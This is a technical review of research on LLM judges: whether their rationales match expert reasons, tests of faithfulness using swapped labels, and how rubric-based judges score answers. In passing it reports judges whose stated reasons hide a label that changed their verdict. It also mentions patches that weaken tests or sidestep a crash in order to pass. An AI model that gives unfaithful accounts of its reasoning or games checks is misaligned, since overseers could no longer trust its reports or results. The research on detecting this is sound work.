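Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured how many of the reasons people give also appear in a judge's rationale. Their project, RationaleRM, starts from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which experts compared pairs of answers and explained their choices. GPT-5 split the explanations for 1,000 comparisons into separate points, keeping specific faults and dropping vague remarks and conflicting statements. Each comparison has between three and seven points, averaging 4.4.

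The judge lists five reasons, the most important first, and then gives its verdict. A second language model pairs the human points with the judge's reasons and scores each match from 0 to 1. Each reason can match only one point, so a judge can't collect credit for several points with one broad remark. The final measure, rationale consistency, is

$$RC = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{S_k}{n_k}$$

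where *N* is the number of comparisons, *S*ₖ is the total match score for comparison *k* and *n*ₖ is its number of human points.

In one comparison, a user wants advertisements for "Tips", with the message that playing a game in advance relieves stress and a limit of 100. The experts preferred the second answer and made four points:

- The first answer never mentions the name "Tips".
- It uses hashtags, which don't suit the advertisements.
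- It goes over 100 characters.
- The second answer leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the second answer. o3's rationale matched three of the four points: the missing name, the broken limit and the missing idea. o3-mini's rationale listed the second answer's emoji, clearly labelled options and heading "Under 100 Characters" as strengths. It matched none of the four points, and it took the heading as evidence about length without checking the length.

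Wang's team tested 19 models at or near the frontier at the start of 2026. The best of them recovered only about 40% of the human points. o3 and o3-mini had similar verdict accuracy over the whole set, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Pro and the smaller Gemini 3 Flash differed in the same way.

The score depends little on which model does the matching, since Qwen and DeepSeek-R1 gave almost identical results. The ranking of the judges also stayed much the same on 207 creative-writing comparisons that other people had annotated.

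Wang and colleagues call a right verdict with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, that term usually refers to a model that behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. Nothing in these experiments indicates an intent to deceive, and o3-mini's rationale about the advertisements is just careless.

### Rewarding the reasons as well

RationaleRM also uses the human points in training. The reward is the product of two parts:

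$$R_{\text{final}} = R_{\text{rationale}} \times R_{\text{outcome}}$$

The outcome part is 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one. The rationale part is average precision, a measure used for search engines that gives more credit to matches that appear earlier. Suppose humans made four points, and the judge's first and third reasons match two of them. The share of reasons so far that match is 1 of 1 at the first match and 2 of 3 at the second, so the score is (1 + 0.67)/4, or 0.42. If the two matching reasons came fourth and fifth, the score would be (0.25 + 0.4)/4, or 0.16.

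Multiplying the parts of the reward means that a judge needs both a correct verdict and good reasons to score well, as with the second-level checker in DeepSeekMath-V2. When Wang's team rewarded the reasons alone, the judge gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning.

The team trained two Qwen3 models with GRPO, changing only the reward between runs.

| Model and reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
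|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, verdict only | 83.6% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, verdict and reasons | 86.7% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, verdict only | 84.9% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, verdict and reasons | 87.1% | 82.0% |

Rewarding good reasons also made the verdicts more accurate, probably because a list of specific faults gives the judge much more to learn from than a single right-or-wrong label. The drawback is that experts must write the explanations.

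Outcome-only training lowered rationale consistency. On the HelpSteer3 comparisons, consistency was 25% before training, 21% after outcome-only training and 37% with the combined reward. On creative writing, the figures were 24%, 17% and 25%, so the combined reward did little more than prevent a decline there.

Before training, 18% of the reasons listed in the rationales praised one answer without comparing it with the other. Outcome-only training raised that share to 62% and replaced specific evidence with statements such as "the code has a logical error", with no indication of where the error is. The combined reward cut the share to almost zero.

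The judges then served as reward models for a policy. On the creative-writing part of Arena Hard v2, the policy scored 62.0% with the outcome-only judge and 69.1% with the other judge. On the hard prompts, it scored 19.1% and 21.2%, respectively, with overlapping confidence intervals, so only the creative-writing gain is clear.

### Two judges with equal accuracy

Lai and colleagues found a similar pattern with a simpler measure. Spurious correctness is the share of a judge's correct verdicts whose rationales miss the decisive reason in a reference rationale. Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, the Reward Reasoning Model, were almost equally accurate on HelpSteer3, at 74.1% and 74.7%, but spurious correctness was 40.0% for Qwen3-14B and 59.0% for RRM-32B.

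Lai's team used each judge to train the same policy, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but on outside tests the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse. The judges' accuracy on labelled pairs had not predicted this difference.

The R-Align training method gives a reward of 1 only if the verdict is right and a second model finds the decisive reason in the rationale. Results for the 14-billion-parameter judge on HelpSteer3, and for the policies trained with it, follow.

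| Judge | Verdict accuracy | Spurious correctness | Policy's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% | 59.1 |
| Outcome-only training | 75.5% | 46.9% | 59.4 |
| R-Align | 76.3% | 29.2% | 61.7 |

The policy had scored 53.9 before any training, so most of its improvement came from having a judge at all. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, outcome-only training barely changed spurious correctness on HelpSteer3. Compared with using the untrained judge, outcome-only training lowered the policy's score by half a point, while R-Align raised it by 1.6 points.

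Lai's team also correlated two measures of each judge with the quality of the resulting policy. The share of HelpSteer3 pairs for which the judge gave both the right verdict and the right reason had a correlation of 0.947, compared with 0.366 for verdict accuracy alone. The gap is large, but it is based on a handful of judges, most of them versions of the same two models.

### Are human reasons the right standard?

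Sun's team objects to both projects because agreement with a reference rationale doesn't establish that a rationale is valid. A rationale can differ from the reference and still be valid, or resemble it while relying on claims that the answers don't support.

In one HelpSteer3 comparison, a user insists that a minister admitted Margaret Thatcher had hypnotized him. One answer replies that a different minister may have called himself "mesmerized", and explains the difference between a metaphor and a literal claim. The experts called this explanation irrelevant, so a judge that finds it useful gets no credit for that reason, though a reasonable reader could agree with the judge. RationaleRM also keeps only the faults from the experts' points, so a judge that chooses a story for its excellent ending gets no credit for that reason unless it matches one of those faults.

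R-Align depends even more on its references, and people wrote few of them. For two of its three benchmarks, Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference after being told which answer had won. This gave it a conclusion to justify, as in Mahan and colleagues' experiment with known winners. Gemini 3 Pro also graded the rationales, and its own had the lowest spurious correctness of any model, 1.7% on one of those benchmarks. Its grades agreed well with people's on 53 examples, but that check tested only whether a rationale matched the reference, not whether the reference was right.

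Lai and colleagues concede that several lines of reasoning can justify the same verdict. But they reply that strong models seldom depart from the references, which suggests that the decisive reason is usually clear. The HelpSteer3 results give this some support, because Gemini 3 Pro built the references from three experts' comments and GPT-5, with its reasoning mode on, missed the decisive reason in only 11.7% of its correct verdicts.

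That figure is compatible with RationaleRM, where the best models recover about 40% of the human points in the same dataset, because Lai's measure requires only the decisive reason, while Wang's counts every specific fault. A judge can have an adequate reason for nearly all its correct verdicts and still miss more than half of what the experts noticed. Low rationale consistency is therefore weak evidence that a particular rationale is unsound. It is better evidence when two judges are compared on the same human points and one consistently recovers half as many, as with o3 and o3-mini.

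### Checking a rationale without a reference

Sun's team proposed DeCert, a method that needs no reference rationale. It treats a rationale as an argument for its verdict and checks whether the argument holds. The judge writes its observations and conclusions under criteria such as correctness, completeness and clarity, whose weights are set beforehand. Other models then score the result in three ways.

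Soundness measures whether the answers support each claim and whether each conclusion follows from the claims before it. A conclusion can't score higher than the weakest claim it depends on.

Coverage measures whether the rationale addresses the issues that matter. A separate model reads the question and both answers, but not the rationale, and lists up to six important issues. The rationale gets credit for each issue it addresses with a valid claim, and more important issues count for more.

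Decision support measures whether the verified conclusions are enough to justify the verdict. It is

$$S_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1 + B}{2}, \qquad B = \sum_{k \,\in\, \text{settled}} w_k d_k \;-\; \sum_{k \,\in\, \text{open}} w_k$$

where *w*ₖ is the weight of criterion *k*. For a criterion that the rationale has settled, *d*ₖ is 1 if it favours the chosen answer, −1 if it favours the other and 0 for a tie. An open criterion counts fully against the verdict.

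For code and science questions, the weights are 0.40 for correctness, 0.25 for following instructions, 0.20 for completeness and 0.15 for clarity. Suppose a rationale shows that the chosen answer wins on the first two but doesn't mention completeness or clarity. Then *B* is 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30, and decision support is 0.65. If the rationale had shown that the answers tie on completeness and clarity, *B* would be 0.65 and decision support about 0.83, so omitting criteria lowers decision support more than showing a tie on them.

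The overall quality is the geometric mean of the three scores:

$$Q = \left(S_{\text{snd}} \times S_{\text{cov}} \times S_{\text{dec}}\right)^{1/3}$$

With scores of 1, 1 and 0, the ordinary average is 0.67 but the geometric mean is 0, so high scores on two measures can't offset a complete failure on the third.

The calculation gives very different overall scores to two rationales that compare the same two answers to a physics question. The question is how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² metres. One answer correctly gives 6.62 hours, and the other gives about five minutes because it divides by 3,600 instead of multiplying. Both rationales choose the correct answer and get 1.000 for decision support. One identifies the conversion error and scores 0.981 overall. The other calls the five-minute figure "factually correct" and prefers 6.62 hours on the grounds that it follows from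 a standard simplification. That rationale gets 0.232 for soundness and 0.500 for coverage, which lowers its overall score to 0.488.

Sun's team tested the scores by damaging existing judgments in known ways. The table shows the share of damaged judgments for which each score fell noticeably.

| Change to the judgment | Soundness | Coverage | Decision support | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented evidence | 90.5% | 24.0% | 19.5% | 89.5% |
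| Key issues removed | 30.4% | 64.1% | 47.8% | 67.4% |
| Verdict reversed, rationale unchanged | 1.0% | 7.0% | 95.5% | 92.0% |

Checking soundness alone almost never detects a reversed verdict, because every claim in the rationale is still true. The combined score also produces false alarms. It fell for roughly one in six judgments when the team added a true advantage of the losing answer, and for one in five when they added true but irrelevant details.

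### What DeCert adds in training

For each pair of answers, the team sampled three judgments from GPT-4o and five from Qwen3-8B. They ranked right verdicts above wrong ones, and ranked judgments with the same verdict by the quality of their rationales. They then fine-tuned on the best judgments before running DPO on about 8,000 pairs of judgments. In around 3,000 of those pairs, both judgments have the right verdict and differ only in their rationales, so the pairs couldn't have been built from outcome labels.

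The comparison models learned from the same source data, with examples selected only by their verdicts.

| Model | RM-Bench, verdict only | RM-Bench, DeCert | JudgeBench, verdict only | JudgeBench, DeCert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.3% | 67.0% | 39.1% | 42.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.5% | 76.2% | 48.3% | 52.0% |

JudgeBench counts a pair as correct only if the judge chooses the right response in both orders. Qwen's gain there is about 13 of 350 pairs, so the RM-Bench result is more reliable. DeCert probably also had more pairs to learn from, since outcome-only training can't use questions on which every sampled verdict is right. Both models still improved on both benchmarks.

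DeCert also brought the judge's reasons closer to human ones, although its training included no human reasons. On RationaleRM's benchmark, average precision was 0.206 for the untrained judge, 0.262 after full training, and 0.221 when training left out the pairs that differ only in their rationales. This partly answers the worry that the judge had merely learned to score well with DeCert's own scoring models.

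The weakest part of DeCert is its list of important issues, which a language model generates so that people don't have to supply reasons. Sun and colleagues compared lists from GPT-4o-mini, the model they used, with issues that people had marked in 500 examples. GPT-4o-mini found only 29% of those issues, and the larger GPT-4o did no better. A rationale can therefore get a full score for coverage while omitting most of what people would have raised.

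### Changing the evidence, then the labels

Sun's team also made small edits to one answer, such as adding or removing an important error, and checked whether the rationale changed to match. Llama's rationales did in 64.5% of cases before training and 88.9% afterwards. The rate at which they repeated claims that the edit had made false fell from 34.0% to 11.1%. The rationales therefore respond to the answers, but the verdict might still depend on something the rationales leave out. The paper acknowledges that its analyses don't establish faithfulness.

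A test of faithfulness can instead keep the answers fixed and change something that shouldn't affect the verdict. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) attached invented labels to pairs of answers, such as a date of 1950 or 2025, and then swapped the labels. They used 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of creative texts. The shift in the table is the percentage-point change in how often the judge chose the first answer after the swap.

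| Judge | Label | Task | Shift | Rationales that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Date | Factual | 30 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Date | Factual | 32 | 57% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Date | Creative | 71 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Author's education | Creative | 74 | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | Author's ethnicity | Factual | 3 | 46% |

In most cases the label affected the verdict, but the rationale never mentioned it. An earlier study, *The Silent Judge* (2025), found that rationales never acknowledged such labels. In the last row, however, Qwen often mentioned ethnicity although it had almost no effect on the verdicts. Whether a rationale mentions a label is therefore a poor guide to how much the label influenced the verdict.

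A date can be relevant to a factual question, since an explanation from 1950 may be out of date. A judge could reasonably consider the date, but its rationale is incomplete if it doesn't say so. The prompt also asked for the choice before the reason, so these rationales could not have influenced the verdicts. The results apply to explanations written after the verdict, and all six judges are now old models.

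### Does writing the evidence first help?

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) varied the order, using 1,000 pairs of summaries and five open-weight judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In most tests, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases with the same meaning, so neither should win. Two people checked 100 of the pairs; one called 94 of them ties and the other called 92 ties.

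The labels attributed one summary to a language model and the other to traditional software. The judges saw the summaries with no labels, the intended labels, swapped labels, or meaningless badges. In a fifth condition, they gave a verdict under swapped labels, learned the intended labels, and judged again.

The simplest of three prompts asked for a verdict and a brief explanation. The second told the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. The third, called Proof-Before-Preference, required notes on each criterion with quotations as evidence. The judge then had to score the summaries using only those notes, which it could not change.

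| Prompt | Ties without labels | Ties with labels | Verdicts changed after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict with brief explanation | 0% | 0% | 76–85% |
| Four criteria | 71–84% | 8–22% | 76–82% |
| Evidence first | 82–94% | 83–93% | 5–22% |

The ranges cover the five judges. Some of the stability in the last row comes from ties, since a judge that nearly always declares a tie has few preferences to reverse. But the criteria prompt also produced mostly ties until the labels were added, and then most of those ties disappeared. With evidence first, the ties remained, which is good evidence that the procedure makes a judge less sensitive to labels.

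It is weaker evidence about why the other verdicts moved. If the judges were following the labels, swapping the labels should reverse their preferences. With the simplest prompt, Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B chose the same summary in all 1,000 cases under both the original and the swapped labels. They clearly responded to the presence of labels but not to their content. They may have changed their verdicts mostly in reaction to being corrected.

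Tapwal and colleagues also compared explanations in cases where the labels left the verdict unchanged. The average distance between the explanations with and without labels was 0.75 to 0.81, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. This figure is hard to interpret. Taken at face value, it means the judges almost completely rewrote their reasons. But by the paper's formula, any value above 0.5 also means that the numerical representations of the two texts point in opposing directions, which would be unusual for two explanations of the same summaries. A second measure showed a more modest effect. Mistral's explanations leaned towards the label's wording in about 43% of these cases, Llama's in 25% to 35%, and the other three judges' in about 10% or less.

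Naming criteria did not make the judges less sensitive to changes of style. When Tapwal's team padded one summary with redundant text, that summary gained 4 to 11 percentage points with the simplest prompt, 9 to 14 with the four-criteria prompt and at most 2 with the evidence-first prompt. A more confident tone had similar effects. The team suggests that a judge can use criteria such as fluency to justify rewarding an assertive style.

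The study covers only summaries and small judges, and it reports no confidence intervals. It describes stability under irrelevant labels as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable explanation. A judge could ignore every label and still give reasons unrelated to its choice.

### What a reader can infer from a good rationale

A specific claim in a rationale is useful regardless of how the judge reached its verdict. If the claim is that an answer used division by 3,600 instead of multiplication, a reader can redo the conversion, and the error counts against the answer even if the judge chose based on a label. A claim like "Response B is more detailed" gives the reader much less to check.

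Even if every claim in a rationale is true, the judge may have missed something important or weighed the faults differently from an expert. The rationale may also leave out other factors that affected the verdict. Testing whether a judge favours recent answers requires swapping the dates and running the judge again. Reading GPT-4o's explanations in Marioriyad's experiment would not have revealed this bias.

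A rationale written before the verdict can influence it, but so can the answers and any labels, which the judge still sees. The Proof-Before-Preference prompt, for example, leaves the labels visible and relies only on an instruction to make the judge use its notes. A more direct test would change a decisive claim in the rationale, keep the question, answers and labels fixed, and check whether the verdict changes to match. Neither Marioriyad's nor Tapwal's experiment does this, so it remains unclear how far a written rationale controls these judges' verdicts.

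## How rubric-based judges score an answer

A rubric-based judge decides on each criterion separately, so anyone can trace how each decision affected the total. This is impossible when a model writes a rationale and then picks a number. The rubric-based score can still be wrong if the rubric omits something important or the judge misapplies a criterion.

### Adding up the criteria

Each criterion *k* in a rubric has a weight *w*ₖ. The judge sets *v*ₖ to 1 if the answer meets the criterion and to 0 if it doesn't. For a rubric with *m* criteria, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, give the score as

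$$s = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{m} w_k v_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{m} \max(w_k, 0)}$$

A negative weight marks something the answer should not do. Only positive weights count in the denominator, so an answer that meets every positive criterion and no negative one scores 1.

In one message from HealthBench, the test of medical conversations, a user asks whether over-the-counter medicine is enough for a friend who ate peanuts and now has a swollen throat, difficulty breathing and a face that is turning pale. Suppose a candidate answer says to call an ambulance and use an adrenaline auto-injector, and warns that an antihistamine is not enough. The table shows how this answer scores on an invented rubric of four criteria, first when the judge decides every criterion correctly and then when it makes one mistake.

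| Criterion | Weight | Correct decisions | One mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance at once | 5 | Met | Met |
| Advises using an adrenaline auto-injector if there is one | 3 | Met | Met |
| Tells the user to watch the friend's breathing | 2 | Not met | Not met |
| Presents over-the-counter medicine as sufficient | −5 | Not met | Met |
| **Score** | | 8/10 = 0.8 | 3/10 = 0.3 |

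In the last column, the judge detected the word "antihistamine" but missed the warning. A wrong decision on a criterion changes the score by the absolute value of that criterion's weight divided by the sum of the positive weights. This mistake changes the score by 0.5, while a mistake on the breathing criterion would have changed it by 0.2.

Suppose a second answer meets all three positive criteria but tells the user to inject the adrenaline into a vein. The injection should go into the outer thigh, and injecting it into a vein could be fatal. No criterion mentions the injection site, so this answer scores 1.0 and outranks the safe one, even though the judge applied every criterion correctly. A judge that scores the answer as a whole might also miss the error, but it could lower the score if it noticed.

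Developers also have to decide how to handle negative totals and criteria the judge cannot assess. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes an open-source framework that raises any negative total to 0, so an answer that only triggers the penalty scores the same as an empty one. The framework's judge can also mark a criterion as one it cannot assess. If the framework skips the breathing criterion for that reason, the first answer scores 8 out of 8, or 1.0, whereas counting the criterion as unmet leaves the score at 0.8.

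Some rubrics use graded levels instead of yes-or-no criteria, but judges often miss the exact level. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Gemini 3 Flash on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations. It matched the reference label 87% of the time on a yes-or-no criterion for factual accuracy, but only 38% to 58% of the time on four graded criteria such as helpfulness. On the graded criteria, it was usually within one level of the reference label. The test had only one yes-or-no criterion, so the difference may partly reflect what each criterion assessed rather than its format.

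### Criteria written by experts

For HealthBench, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, about ten each, and weighted them by importance. Each conversation needs its own list because advice that is essential in one emergency may be irrelevant in another.

The resulting scores can be surprisingly low. Gemini 2.5 Flash's answer to the peanut message was to call emergency services immediately, give no over-the-counter medicine and use an EpiPen. It scored 0.208 on the physicians' rubric, and a fuller answer from Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.338. Both answers contained the most urgent advice, but the score also depends on how much else the physicians wanted, so a score of 0.2 doesn't mean that an answer is 80% wrong. Rubric scores are therefore more useful for comparing answers to the same question than as absolute grades.

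Tkachenko and colleagues found that HealthBench's expert-written answers don't score highly on its rubrics either. The rubrics may require more than a physician would normally say in one reply, or experts may disagree about what a reply should include. Expert rubrics can also be badly worded. For example, they left out the chemistry section of another benchmark, ProfBench, because some of its criteria were vague or inconsistent about numerical precision.

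### Criteria written by a model

Language models can write rubrics for far less money than experts can, and they can read background material that an expert would have no time for. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI, 2026) applies this to software bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explored a code repository for up to 30 turns, searching files and reading the relevant functions, and then wrote a checklist with each item weighted from 1 (nice to have) to 3 (essential).

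The checklist covers four areas: whether the patch changes the right code and no more, does what the bug report asks, avoids tricks such as weakening the tests, and should run without errors. GPT-5 then reads each candidate patch and decides whether it meets each criterion. This step doesn't involve running the code, so it needs no working installation of the software.

The test used the 500 problems in SWE-Bench Verified. Two Qwen3 models each wrote 16 patches per problem, and each method picked one. The table shows the share of chosen patches that passed the benchmark's hidden tests.

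| How the patch is chosen | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Most similar to the other patches | 33.2% | 47.6% |
| Overall judgment by GPT-5 | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Tests written by an agent | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Similarity to an agent's own patch | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| Rubric written by an agent | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

Choosing by rubric score closed between 56% and 63% of the gap between random and perfect choice. The scores agreed fairly well with the real tests. For the Qwen3-32B patches, the ROC-AUC was 0.886, which means a randomly picked passing patch has a higher rubric score than a randomly picked failing one about 89% of the time.

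Much of the rubrics' advantage over an overall judgment may come from reading the repository. GPT-5 saw only the problem and the patch when it gave its overall judgment. When Sonnet wrote rubrics without access to the code, the results fell by 4.0 points for Qwen3-32B and 1.4 for Qwen3-Coder. The rubric was then slightly worse than the overall judgment for Qwen3-32B and 2.6 points better for Qwen3-Coder. The criteria also became vaguer. One required a change to the file that generates the HTML for keyboard keys, while the version written with access to the code named the class and the file.

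Some patches passed the tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric. One was for a crash in the plotting library Matplotlib, where some code received no renderer (the object that draws the image). The patch avoided the crash by returning an empty box instead of supplying a renderer. Across these low-scoring patches, GPT-5 classified 54% of the failed criteria as useful objections and the other 46% as redundant, too prescriptive or otherwise misplaced. Even the human developers' patches averaged 0.82 on Sonnet's rubrics. They most often lost points for changing code in a different place from the one the rubric prescribed.

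The model that wrote the rubric affected the results more than the model that judged with it. On the Qwen3-Coder patches, selecting with rubrics from the best models yielded a passing patch about 54% of the time, compared with about 43% for rubrics from Qwen3-32B, which was not much better than random choice. With Sonnet's rubrics, replacing GPT-5 with the smaller GPT-5-mini as the judge lowered the result only from 54.2% to 52.6%, within the margin of error. Clear criteria are also easier to apply consistently. When GPT-5 judged the same criteria five times, its verdicts varied on 2% of Sonnet's criteria and 9% of Qwen3-32B's.

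In less technical subjects, machine-written rubrics rank answers differently from expert-written ones. Tkachenko's team had GPT-5.1 draft five rubrics per question and kept the one that best separated a strong model's answers from a weak model's. The team then added missing requirements and removed criteria that the weak model met more often than the strong one or that an evasive answer could satisfy. Across four benchmarks, rankings from these refined rubrics had an average correlation of 0.43 with rankings from the expert rubrics, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The best competing method reached 0.39. The refined rubrics had about 32 criteria, while combining all five drafts gave about 103 criteria and a correlation of 0.40.

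### How often a judge is right about one criterion

The most direct evidence for current uses comes from RuVerBench, a set of 2,458 human-labelled decisions. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) built it from research reports averaging 7,100 tokens and coding-agent work records averaging 49,400. They report balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on met criteria and its accuracy on unmet criteria, so random guessing scores 50%.

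Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the best judge of research reports, scoring 94.7%, and GPT-5.4 was the best judge of coding records, scoring 89.4%. Measured against the final labels, human annotators averaged 94.5% on the reports and 90.5% on the coding records, so the best models were about as accurate as a single annotator. Smaller models did worse, especially on the long coding records, where Qwen3.5-9B scored 71.6%.

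Peng and colleagues found two common mistakes. Judges accept partial evidence as if it met the whole criterion, or they add requirements the criterion doesn't contain. In an example based on a real case, a coding assistant refuses to show a secret key and cites the hidden instruction that forbids it. The criterion says the assistant must not reveal its hidden instructions. The judge marks the criterion as met because the assistant kept the key secret, even though the assistant revealed the instruction by citing it.

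*RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower figures because it collects difficult cases. It started with criteria for ordinary chat answers and dropped those on which four models agreed immediately. The remaining 3,486 decisions form an easy set, where the models agreed on a second look, and a hard set, where two other judgments were needed to settle the disagreement. GPT-4o, an old model that many benchmarks have used as a judge, scored 84.4% on the easy set and 56.0% on the hard one. On the hard set, Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.0% and GPT-5.1 scored 72.3%.

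Models supplied RubricEval's labels, and people who checked 160 of them agreed with 85%. o3 scored highest on the hard set, at 84.8%, but it was also one of the two models that settled the labels there. RubricEval is therefore better for showing that judges differ on disputed criteria than for estimating how often they are wrong in ordinary use.

In professional subjects, experts' decisions can serve as labels. Tkachenko's team compared four models with experts on more than 3,400 answer-criterion pairs from ProfBench. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. GPT-5 mini reached 0.58, and three larger models reached between 0.56 and 0.58. On a subset of 367 criteria, GPT-5 mini agreed with the experts 72.5% of the time, while non-experts did so 64.0% of the time.

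GPT-5 mini gave the same decision in 97.2% of comparisons between repeated runs. It was much more consistent than accurate, so running it again would correct few of its mistakes. On RuVerBench, majority voting helped most with the long coding records, but nearly all the gain came from the first three to five votes.

The effect of these mistakes on the total score depends on whether they are random. With ten equally weighted criteria and an independent 10% chance of a mistake on each, all ten decisions are right only 35% of the time, and the mistakes give the score a standard deviation of about 0.09. With 40 criteria, that falls to about 0.05. A judge that regularly accepts partial evidence will give inflated scores however long the rubric is.

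### One criterion at a time or the whole list

A judge can assess each criterion in a separate request or all of them in one. Pan's team measured the balanced accuracy of both methods on part of RubricEval, with and without a written rationale before each decision.

| Method | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole list, no rationale | 61.0% | 63.4% |
| Whole list, with rationale | 69.9% | 70.4% |
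| One criterion at a time, no rationale | 69.0% | 75.5% |
| One criterion at a time, with rationale | 77.4% | 82.2% |

Judging each criterion in a separate request, rather than the whole list at once, improved accuracy by 7 to 12 points. The benchmark's design probably inflates this gain, because the team kept only criteria on which models had disagreed when judging whole lists, then took the labels from judgments of single criteria.

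On RuVerBench, where people supplied the labels, judging several criteria together made little consistent difference to accuracy for research reports. For coding records, however, every model that Peng's team tested lost accuracy once a request contained four or five criteria, often by more than 10 points. The evidence for one criterion may be scattered over tens of thousands of tokens, and a judge given five criteria has to find the evidence for all of them in a single pass.

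A third comparison found little effect. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three LLM judges with Jev, a commercial model that returns only probabilities for the permitted answers, on 5,003 pairs with human labels from seven benchmarks. When the LLM judges took one criterion at a time, Jev was significantly more accurate in four of 27 comparisons and significantly less accurate in four. When they read the whole rubric, Jev was more accurate in four and less accurate in three. Most of the texts were short, so the judges had less to search through than on RuVerBench's coding records.

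### Judges are more lenient with longer lists

A longer list can also change how a judge interprets each item. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, gave judges 500 conversations and 57 rules simplified from OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. In one conversation, a user asks whether a 10-year-old can safely take melatonin to sleep. The assistant says that it is generally safe and suggests trying it for a few weeks. When Claude Haiku 5.5 was given only a rule against giving regulated advice, it found that this response broke the rule. When it was given all 57 rules, it found no violation.

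This happened with all six judges in the study. Depending on the judge, between 65% and 79% of the rules had a significantly different violation rate inside the full set, and almost all the changes were towards leniency. The largest shifts were often on style rules, such as being concise, but the judges also became more lenient on rules that OpenAI gives the highest priority, including one about preventing imminent harm.

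Liao and colleagues also counted how often a judge's verdict on the full set of rules contradicted its verdicts on the individual rules, treating the set as broken if any rule was broken. The rate rose from 10–30% with two rules to 40–80% with all 57. Part of that rise is arithmetic, since more separate checks produce more false alarms, as with verifiers that check solutions step by step. The arithmetic doesn't explain the leniency on individual rules, because there the team compared verdicts on the same rule and the same conversation.

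When the judges had to list a verdict for every rule before judging the set, the final verdict almost always matched the list. They were combining their verdicts correctly, but the verdicts on individual rules had become more lenient. Without an answer key, some of this leniency may be justified, since a rule about thoroughness can reasonably limit a rule about being concise, although the judges had no instructions about which rules should take priority.

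In a weighted rubric, similar leniency would raise the score, because the judge would mark more of the positive criteria as met and apply fewer penalties. Adding criteria could then change an answer's results on the existing ones. Liao's team trained a judge to match its own separate verdicts, which lowered the inconsistency rate from 71% to 38%. Rewriting the rules to state priorities and exceptions also helped. With the two best rewritten sets, 18% and 21% of conversations changed from inconsistent to consistent, and 4% changed the other way.

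### Whether a rationale for each criterion helps

In RubricEval's comparison, writing a rationale before each decision raised accuracy by 7 to 9 points, whether the judge saw one criterion or the whole list. It also seems to make the choice of judge less important. When Pan's team had three judges score the same answers, the scores ranged from 55% to 80% with whole lists and no rationales, and from 62% to 74% with separate criteria and rationales.

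Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-4.1 don't reason before answering unless a prompt asks them to. Newer judges often do, and it is less clear that more reasoning helps them. In the Scale AI study, raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from low to high improved the choice of patches from 54.2% to 55.0%, a difference well within the margin of error. In Liao's study, making judges go through every rule reduced inconsistency for three of the six judges and increased it for two. Autorubric lets users set the amount of reasoning because its developers consider the evidence mixed.

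Jev receives the whole rubric in one request and returns a probability for each permitted answer, without writing anything. Rao and Callison-Burch call this kind of judge a decision model, and they also tested an open-weight one, Perplexity's Decider. They compared both with LLM judges that wrote an explanation with every verdict, using the cheaper models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. On HealthBench criteria, Jev was right 77.1% of the time, while the three LLM judges ranged from 70.4% to 79.6%. When the LLM judges took one criterion at a time, the Decider was significantly more accurate in eight of its 27 comparisons with them and less accurate in five.

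Jev judged all the material for about six cents, and the LLM judges cost 29 to 325 times as much. The results show that a small specialized model can often match a cheap general one on short texts with clear criteria. They don't show that rationales are useless, because the models differ in their training as well as in whether they write rationales.

The LLM judges' reasoning also failed to correct many of Jev's mistakes. On criteria with graded levels, 96% of the LLM verdicts on Jev's most confident errors gave the same wrong answer. About half would have if the judges had erred independently. For the Decider, the share of matching wrong verdicts was 87%. Sending a decision model's uncertain cases to one of these LLM judges therefore saved money but improved accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge.

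One possible cause is that the human raters followed conventions missing from the criteria. On a set of learners' essays, Jev and the LLM judges gave lower grades than the raters and matched their exact grade at most 30% of the time. The Decider matched it 47% of the time, close to the 51% agreement among the raters themselves, so missing conventions can't be the whole explanation. On RuVerBench's yes-or-no criteria, the three leading judges shared only 16% to 21% of their errors, which leaves more room for one judge to correct another.

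## Free rationales, rubrics and overall judgments compared

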